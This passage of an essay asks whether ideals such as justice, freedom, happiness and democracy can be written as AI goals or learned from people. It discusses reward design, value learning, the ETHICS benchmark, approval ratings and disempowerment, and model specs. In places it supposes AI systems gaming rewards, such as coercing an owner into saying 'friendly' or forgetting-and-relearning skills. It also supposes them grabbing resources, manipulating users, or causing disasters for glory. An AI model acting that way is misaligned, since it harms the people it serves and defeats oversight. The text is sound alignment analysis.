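**Quantity or limit.** Happiness has no obvious maximum. Freedom can have one if the list of possible goals is finite, but more freedom is better until that maximum is reached. V-Dem's measure of democracy stops at 1, rights prohibit certain actions, and the planetary boundaries set safe ranges. Justice can take either form, since a higher minimum is always better under maximin, whereas Nozick's entitlements are limits. Limits are harder to write as rewards, because Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out thresholds. Abel and Ho mention recent methods for goals such as keeping a quantity within a range, so this disadvantage may shrink. Once written, limits are safer because an agent gains nothing by going far beyond them, whereas a sum without an upper limit, the form that best suits reinforcement learning, gives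 an agent the most reason to go to extremes.

**Lack of an agreed measure.** Ecological balance is the easiest of these goals to measure in an agreed way, as long as the programmer wants only one of its parts. Scientists agree about how to measure carbon dioxide, though not about which Hill number best describes diversity. Surveys of happiness reliably show whether many things make people more or less happy, but not by how much. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy hardly changes under several alternative formulas, yet political scientists still dispute whether democracy has declined. Courts rule on whether rights were violated but don't quantify the violation. Justice has the most exact formulas, but they often conflict. For example, giving groups equal error rates is usually incompatible with giving them equally reliable scores. Freedom is the hardest to measure in an agreed way, because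 counting options or calculating bits of influence treats trivial choices like important ones unless somebody first decides which options matter.

**Agreed meaning.** Human rights have the most settled meaning, because governments have adopted written lists of them and judges have interpreted those lists for decades. People still disagree about particular rights, but they are arguing about the same text. Happiness is next. Calling a whole life happy expresses approval, as Gallie's first condition for a contested concept requires, but calling a state of mind happy need not. Gallie himself counted justice and democracy as contested. He mentioned liberty only as an ideal that had lost ground to democracy, but freedom seems to meet his conditions too, since some people value having many options and others value having no master. Ecological balance has the least settled meaning. People who want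 to restore nature can't agree on a shared model, because some want to return it to its state in 1492 and others to its state 13,000 years ago. It therefore looks more like one of the confused concepts that Gallie wanted to distinguish from contested ones.

**Danger at the maximum.** This ranking depends mostly on what an AI could do to people while raising its score. Ecological balance is the most dangerous of the six as a sole goal because a planet without humans can be within every planetary boundary. Happiness requires minds, but they needn't be human or able to do anything except enjoy themselves. Freedom and democracy are safer because, on most definitions, they require people who can act and vote, though an AI might still manipulate those people or make them dependent on it. The danger of justice depends on the formula used. Maximin, for example, is dangerous if it counts only the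 living.

Human rights can fall at either end of the scale, depending on whether the AI tries to minimise violations by anyone or only avoids committing them itself. No other ideal changes so much with the way the programmer writes it. Even a limit on the AI's own actions isn't perfectly safe, because an AI that maximised its certainty of staying within the limit might take over more and more resources.

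### Glory and self-development

If these six features are the important ones, they should also help with ideals that were not used to choose them. Bostrom listed two such ideals, glory and self-development.

Glory depends on history, because a general who wins by bribing the enemy hasn't earned any. It also depends on possibility, because a victory that was never in doubt brings little glory. It is relational, because it requires other people's admiration. Fame is easy to measure but is a poor proxy for glory. People also disagree about which deeds deserve admiration. Gallie's imaginary championship is nearly a definition of glory, so glory is probably about as hard to define as justice.

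Glory would also be dangerous to maximise. Wars and disasters produce heroes, so an AI whose goal was glory might have a reason to cause them. A society's glory may depend more on its greatest achievement than on its average one. Skalse and Abate describe a rule for ranking policies by their best result on any of several rewards. This rule isn't a weighted sum of the rewards, so in general no Markovian reward can express it either.

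Glory is relational, but it is also competitive, which the table leaves out. The first person to climb a mountain gets more glory than the hundredth, and if everyone had equal glory, it might not count as glory at all. One person's vote or fair trial, by contrast, needn't make anyone else's less valuable. An AI that tried to increase everyone's glory at once might hardly change the total.

Although self-development belongs to individuals and a program could test their skills, its dependence on history makes it hard to write as a utility function, as the table suggests. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also tries to beat the previous day's time. If only improvements count, the runner's best strategy is to slow down and speed up again repeatedly. An AI that got a point for each point of improvement in people's skills would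 have a similar incentive. It would earn 10 points if someone learned a language, going from 0 to 10, but 20 in total if it then made that person forget the language and learn it again.

The standard solution is to subtract as much for getting worse as the agent gains for getting better. The second history then scores 10 − 10 + 10 = 10, the same as the first. But if every change counts equally in both directions and later changes count as much as earlier ones, the total is always the final level minus the initial level, whatever happens in between. Implanting the language in someone's brain overnight would then be just as good as ten years of study, though many people would say that the person with the implant hadn't developed at all.

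A programmer who agreed with them would need a record of how people acquired their abilities, as well as their property. The program would also need information about what each person could have become, which is another modal feature. Somebody would also have to decide which abilities are worth developing, since some, such as a talent for fraud, are harmful.

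## Learning the ideals from people instead of writing them down

People learn to use words such as "fair" and "free" without seeing a definition that a computer could run. If a machine can do the same, the programmer doesn't need a formula for justice or glory. Soon after *Superintelligence* came out, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that Bostrom had greatly overestimated the difficulty of giving a machine such ideals.

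Bostrom uses vision, a central problem of AI, to show how complex an effortless ability can be. Davis pointed out that Bostrom also assumes researchers will solve vision on the way to superintelligence. Davis thought that learning to understand ethics as people now do was one of the easier problems in AI. A superintelligence would have to learn it in any case, since it couldn't follow most stories without knowing what people consider wrong, and it would be a poor manipulator if it came across as amoral. Davis found it hard to see any technical difficulty in getting a superintelligence to follow human morality once it understood it.

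Davis also suggested that the programmer choose some admirable people who are dead, so that the AI can't change their minds, and tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The AI would have read their biographies. Davis meant this only as a minimum standard, which would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving people. Like a right, the rule limits the AI's actions rather than giving it a quantity to maximise.

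The method depends heavily on the list of people. Davis would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that worked out its own. But many admired people of 1700 accepted slavery, and hardly any of them thought that women should vote. The word "mostly" also makes the standard a majority vote of the dead people on the list, so whoever draws it up has great influence over the result. A reader in the *Superintelligence 20* discussion added that the AI could rewrite the biographies. Another replied that programmers could avoid this by making the goal refer to the people themselves, not their biographies.

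The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, replied in 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply argues that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. It also questions the comparison with vision. Researchers can easily tell whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but people disagree about the answers to ethical questions, and an AI with bad ethics may be just as powerful as one with good ethics.

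MIRI's third point is about when to specify the AI's goal. Suppose the goal is to do what Gandhi would want. If programmers write this goal before the AI is very capable, they have to define "Gandhi" and "want" themselves. If they wait until the AI can work out the meaning, they need some other way to make sure it is honest with them in the meantime.

### Values as something to find out

Bostrom didn't recommend writing the ideals in code either. Later in the same chapter he turned to value learning, which *Superintelligence 21*, from the same reading group, summarises. The AI's goal refers to values that it doesn't yet know, and it treats what people say and do as evidence about them. It gives a probability to each way the world might be and, for each of these, to each utility function that might be the right one. The expected value of an action A is then

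EV(A) = Σ P(w given A) × [Σ P(U is right given w) × U(w)],

where the first sum runs over possible worlds w and the second over possible utility functions U.

This differs from reinforcement learning. Suppose the AI's owner calls some of its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something else, so it gains nothing by tricking the owner into saying it, which would only make the evidence less reliable. One participant in the discussion objected that only the owner's words label an action as friendly, so the AI might conclude that torturing the owner into saying "friendly" is friendly too. Another answered that this depends on whether the AI takes the word to be a sign of friendliness or what makes an action friendly. The answer seems right, but it means the programmer still has to specify what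 people's words are evidence of.

Uncertainty about values also creates a problem of scale. Suppose an AI doesn't know whether justice means maximin or the sum, and has to choose between (10, 10) and (9, 100). The equal world scores 1 point higher under maximin, and the unequal world scores 89 points higher under the sum. If the AI uses these scores directly, it will choose the unequal world unless it is more than about 98.9% sure of maximin. If it first rescales both rules so that the better world scores 1 and the worse one 0, it will choose the equal world as soon as maximin is more likely than not. More evidence would normally remove the uncertainty, but with a contested concept it may only show more precisely how people disagree.

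### Does a language model already have the answer?

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. It therefore learns how people use "justice" in the same way it learns how they use any other word. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to most ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's leading writers more optimistic.

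Barnett distinguished three achievements that people often confuse:

- **Understanding.** The AI knows what people value, but may lie about it or stay silent.
- **Identification.** People have a function they can consult, which tells them how good any outcome is.
- **Caring.** The AI actually pursues what the function favours.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values and thought that making it care about them was a further problem. His argument was about identifying those values in a form developers could use. In a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, someone wishes for their mother to get out of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills or injures her. GPT-4 could tell a good rescue from a bad one and explain the difference. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model about any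 outcome and use its answers as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave the main reply in a comment that Barnett quotes. As Soares remembered the older debate, people assumed that an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they valued, and "the hard bit is in making it care". His point is a good reply to anyone who thinks GPT-4 solved the whole problem, but Barnett had said explicitly that it didn't. Much of the remaining dispute was about what MIRI's writers had believed years earlier, which Barnett considered less important than what they believe now.

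Barnett's argument weakens one part of Bostrom's. Bostrom wrote that any definition of happiness must eventually consist of mathematical operators and addresses in memory. A language model is a program of this kind, and it can sort just acts from unjust ones. But nobody wrote the model's definition of justice, and nobody can read it in the model's billions of numbers. Barnett accepts that human values are too complex to code by hand, and concludes only that an AI has to learn them.

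An ordinary person's judgement may also be a poor goal for a maximiser. Someone who judges rescues well may misjudge a world full of hedonium, or have no opinion about it. Looking back a year later, Barnett put more weight on behaviour, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as people intend rather than with disastrous literalness. That is some evidence about caring as well as understanding, but it comes from systems answering requests, not from an agent free to reshape the world.

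### Justice and pleasure in the same test

Learning ideals from people may help with some ideals more than others. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) made an early comparison possible with ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples that tests several moral ideas separately.

The justice questions ask whether a claim such as "X deserves Y because of Z" is reasonable, or whether an explanation justifies treating somebody differently. The questions on duties ask, for example, whether someone has a good excuse for refusing a request. The utilitarian questions ask which of two events would be more pleasant for the person involved, such as eating a sour apple or an equally sour laundry capsule. The table shows the percentage that two language models got right on the normal test:

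| | Random guessing | GPT-3 | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 | 15.2 | 59.9 |
| Duties | 6.3 | 15.9 | 64.1 |
| Pleasantness | 50.0 | 73.7 | 81.9 |

Justice looks much harder than pleasantness, but the scoring explains most of the gap. In the justice test, a model scored only if it got a whole group of related questions right. Guessing four yes-or-no answers correctly has a chance of 1 in 16, or 6.3%. If ALBERT's mistakes were independent of each other, its 59.9% would mean that it answered about 88% of the individual justice questions correctly, more than its score for pleasantness. Its mistakes probably came in clusters, which would make the true figure lower. The test therefore gives no good reason to think that either ideal was harder to learn. (GPT-3 saw only a few examples, while ALBERT had special training on the dataset.)

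These models are long out of date, so the design of the test matters more than their scores. Hendrycks and colleagues had several people label each example and threw out those with too much disagreement. This is sensible if the aim is to test basic knowledge, but it removes the questions that make justice hard to define, such as whether (10, 10) is better than (9, 100). The pleasantness questions are about one person at a time, so they avoid the problem of adding up happiness. A model could get a perfect score on both tests without helping a programmer make these choices.

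Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 disputed cases to see whether models could tell them from clear ones. Three models scored between 56% and 69%, where 50% is chance. A model that can't recognise a dispute will answer a contested question about democracy as if it were a clear case.

The pleasantness test produced a utility function, which assigns a number to any event that can be described in a sentence. The version learned by another model, RoBERTa-large, gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2 and winning $101,000 a score of 14.9. It also ranked the death of everyone on Earth above being in a severe car accident. Such mistakes do little harm in a quiz, but an agent that maximised this function would prefer everyone's death to a car crash. Today's models are unlikely to make those particular mistakes, but a powerful maximiser may find errors that no ordinary test would reveal.

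### What users approve of

Developers train language models on people's reactions as well as on existing text. In a common method, people compare possible answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as a reward. If people prefer answers that please them at the time, this method may teach an AI to promote satisfaction rather than freedom.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this conflict in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI. They say a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support clearing a forest, an AI could mislead them about which species live there, pressure them into caring less about those species, or write a public comment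 for them that doesn't express what they think. This definition is close to the idea of freedom as how people reach their choices, and has little to do with how many options they have.

In 1.5 million conversations, serious potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed stories of persecution, passed judgement on a user's partner, or wrote private messages for users to send word for word.

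Approval fell well below average when there were signs that users had actually made a judgement or taken an action that wasn't really their own. Some regretted sending messages Claude had written, and one said, "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. People can therefore give high ratings to a conversation that reduced their freedom if they don't notice the loss.

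It is less clear whether training on approval makes AI more disempowering. The ratings came from people who chose to give them, applied to whole conversations, and couldn't show whether the same users would have preferred a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations meant to invite disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. The preference model then picked the best of up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as the answers overall, so using it to choose answers neither increased disempowerment much nor reduced it. People can also like an AI that leaves decisions to them, as the users of the empowerment-trained coding assistant did.

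Approval is an even weaker guide to ideals that concern other people. If an AI helps a landlord write an unfair letter to a tenant, the landlord can give the AI a good rating, but the tenant can't rate it at all. The same is true of citizens affected by a campaign that an AI helps to design, and of the fish in a polluted river. User ratings give some indication of whether users are satisfied, so they favour happiness, or at least a proxy for it, over justice, democracy and ecological balance.

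### Looking for democracy inside a model

Some researchers look for an ideal in a model's internal activity rather than in its answers. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, did this with three small open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3. They think democracy depends on people seeing themselves as members of a shared public world, with roles, responsibilities, relationships and common purposes.

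To study roles, they gave each model 100 everyday situations, such as finding a lost dog, and told it to respond as a "communal" person or as an "independent" one. They compared the model's internal activity in the two cases and found the direction in which it differed most consistently. They then gave the model 35 new situations without either word and measured where its activity fell between the two. A score of 0 means independent and 1 means communal, although scores can go outside this range. The other rows of the table use the same method with different words, and honesty serves as a comparison:

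| | Llama 2 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role (communal) | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Purpose (collaborative) | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Responsibility (obligated) | 0.22 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| Relationship (accountable) | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Honesty | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that developers have trained honesty into these models but neglected what democracy requires. The scores for roles were low in all three models and changed little when the researchers replaced "communal" with "embedded" in a related test. But the comparison with honesty is questionable, because dishonesty is the opposite of honesty, while independence isn't the opposite of democracy. Condorcet's jury theorem even requires voters to judge independently. When the researchers compared "civic" with "procedural", "transactional" and "detached" in Llama 2, the model leaned towards "civic" each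 time.

Ceresa and Ceresa acknowledge that they measured internal representations, not behaviour, so a model with a low score might still give excellent advice about elections. Larger or newer models might also give different results. The concepts they chose reflect one view of democracy, in which taking part in public life matters most. Someone who thinks democracy mainly means being able to remove a government would have tested different words.

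### Ideals in plain English

In an essay that Barnett quotes, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained why programmers couldn't just tell a young AI to become friendly once it was clever enough. They would have to write that instruction in code, and the machine would have no way to interpret what they meant. Developers can now give language models such instructions in ordinary language. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which describes how it should act and why. OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec.

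One way to train on such a text is to have a language model judge possible answers by the text's principles, then use those judgements as training data. This method is much closer to Davis's instruction about admirable people than to the formula Bostrom's programmer looks for.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) organises its guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Human agency is close to freedom, and care might include happiness. Justice, democracy and ecological balance aren't among the five headings, but an AI could still have to consider them, for instance when deciding what counts as harm.

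Writing "human agency" is far easier than choosing the parameters in Heitzig and Potham's formula for power. But the phrase doesn't settle whether agency means having many options, being free from pressure or having no master, or what an AI should do when a user asks it to make all their decisions. Agreeing seems faithful to what the user wants, while refusing might protect their agency. A formula would force the developer to choose in advance, whereas prose can leave the choice to the model's judgement, which is useful if the model judges well but hard to check if it doesn't.

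The training also has to work in situations the developers didn't anticipate. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested this on older Claude models. A model trained to advise people about their ethical dilemmas almost completely stopped misbehaving in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas of its own. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases similar to the test, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits didn't. Learning the reasons for good behaviour seems to have carried over to new situations better than practising the right answers.

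Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. A model might therefore respect people's choices when it gives advice but not when it manages a company's staff. This doesn't contradict the more encouraging evidence, since some methods may carry over much better than the usual ones. Neither source compares justice with happiness or any other ideal, so it remains unknown whether some ideals carry over better than others.

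### Asking people which values are wiser

A constitution can be too vague to guide an AI, and approval ratings don't show why people like an answer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a method meant to avoid both problems. The paper defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open, and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value.

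The method has three steps:

1. A chatbot interviews people about what an AI should consider in a particular situation, such as when a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion.
2. It turns their answers into "values cards". Instead of "freedom", a card might ask whether the AI can help the girl make her own choice without pushing an agenda. Instead of "authority", it might ask whether the AI can help her find people with more experience of life.
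3. Other participants see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. The result is a moral graph, a network in which links lead from each value to a wiser one.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, often did well without anyone naming those people experts.

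The cards are an improvement on one-word ideals, because people who disagree about "freedom" and "authority" may agree that both cards describe good advice. But the study measured what participants thought of the process, and Klingefjord and colleagues left training an AI on the graph for future work. Judgements of wisdom could also form a cycle, like the votes on the library, the park and the pool. Klingefjord and colleagues say that the method isn't the best approach when one side can win only if the other loses. Many questions of justice and democracy are conflicts of this kind over shares and power, so the method suits them less well than it suits advice.

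### Who answers the six questions?

Learning helps most with the second of the six questions, how to measure an ideal. A language model can read about a worker who lost her job and judge whether her employer treated her fairly, even though nobody has written a test for fairness. It can even take past events and possibilities into account if the description includes them. If the text says that Bob stole Ann's bicycle, the model can conclude that he should give it back. But an AI acting in the world still has to find out whether he stole it, and knowing what "stolen" means doesn't give it the records it lacks.

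Learning ideals from people can also partly answer the fifth question, whether more of an ideal is always better. People's judgements reflect many limits that they would struggle to state, such as the point at which help becomes interference. A model can learn these limits, provided people have described or rated cases on both sides of them.

When an AI learns an ideal from people, whoever supplies the data mostly decides which account of the ideal it uses, whose interests count and how to add them up. In clear cases, it may hardly matter who those people are. Hendrycks and colleagues asked people in India to judge everyday moral examples labelled by English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and their answers matched the labels 93.9% of the time. On disputed questions, the choice of people could decide the result. A developer could let the public choose, as supporters of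 democratic alignment propose, but would then need to decide who votes and how to count the votes.

If developers don't choose how to weigh people's views, a model that learns from text gives more weight to the views that are written down more often. Few people would propose this rule, under which a prolific columnist counts for more than a village of people who can't write. Animals and future generations have written nothing, so a model can learn about their interests only from what humans have said. If most writing about American nature treats its condition in 1492 as the natural state, a model may learn that baseline too, even if nobody decided it was right.

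The data contain the least information about what an ideal looks like at its maximum. People have written about electrodes and worlds full of hedonium, so a language model can learn that most people reject both. But a powerful maximiser might find a world that nobody has described, and a learned function's score for that world would be a guess. Developers could ask people to judge such worlds before the AI creates them. The AI would have to describe each world, though, and for any world complicated enough to be worth asking about, people's verdict might depend on what the AI left out.
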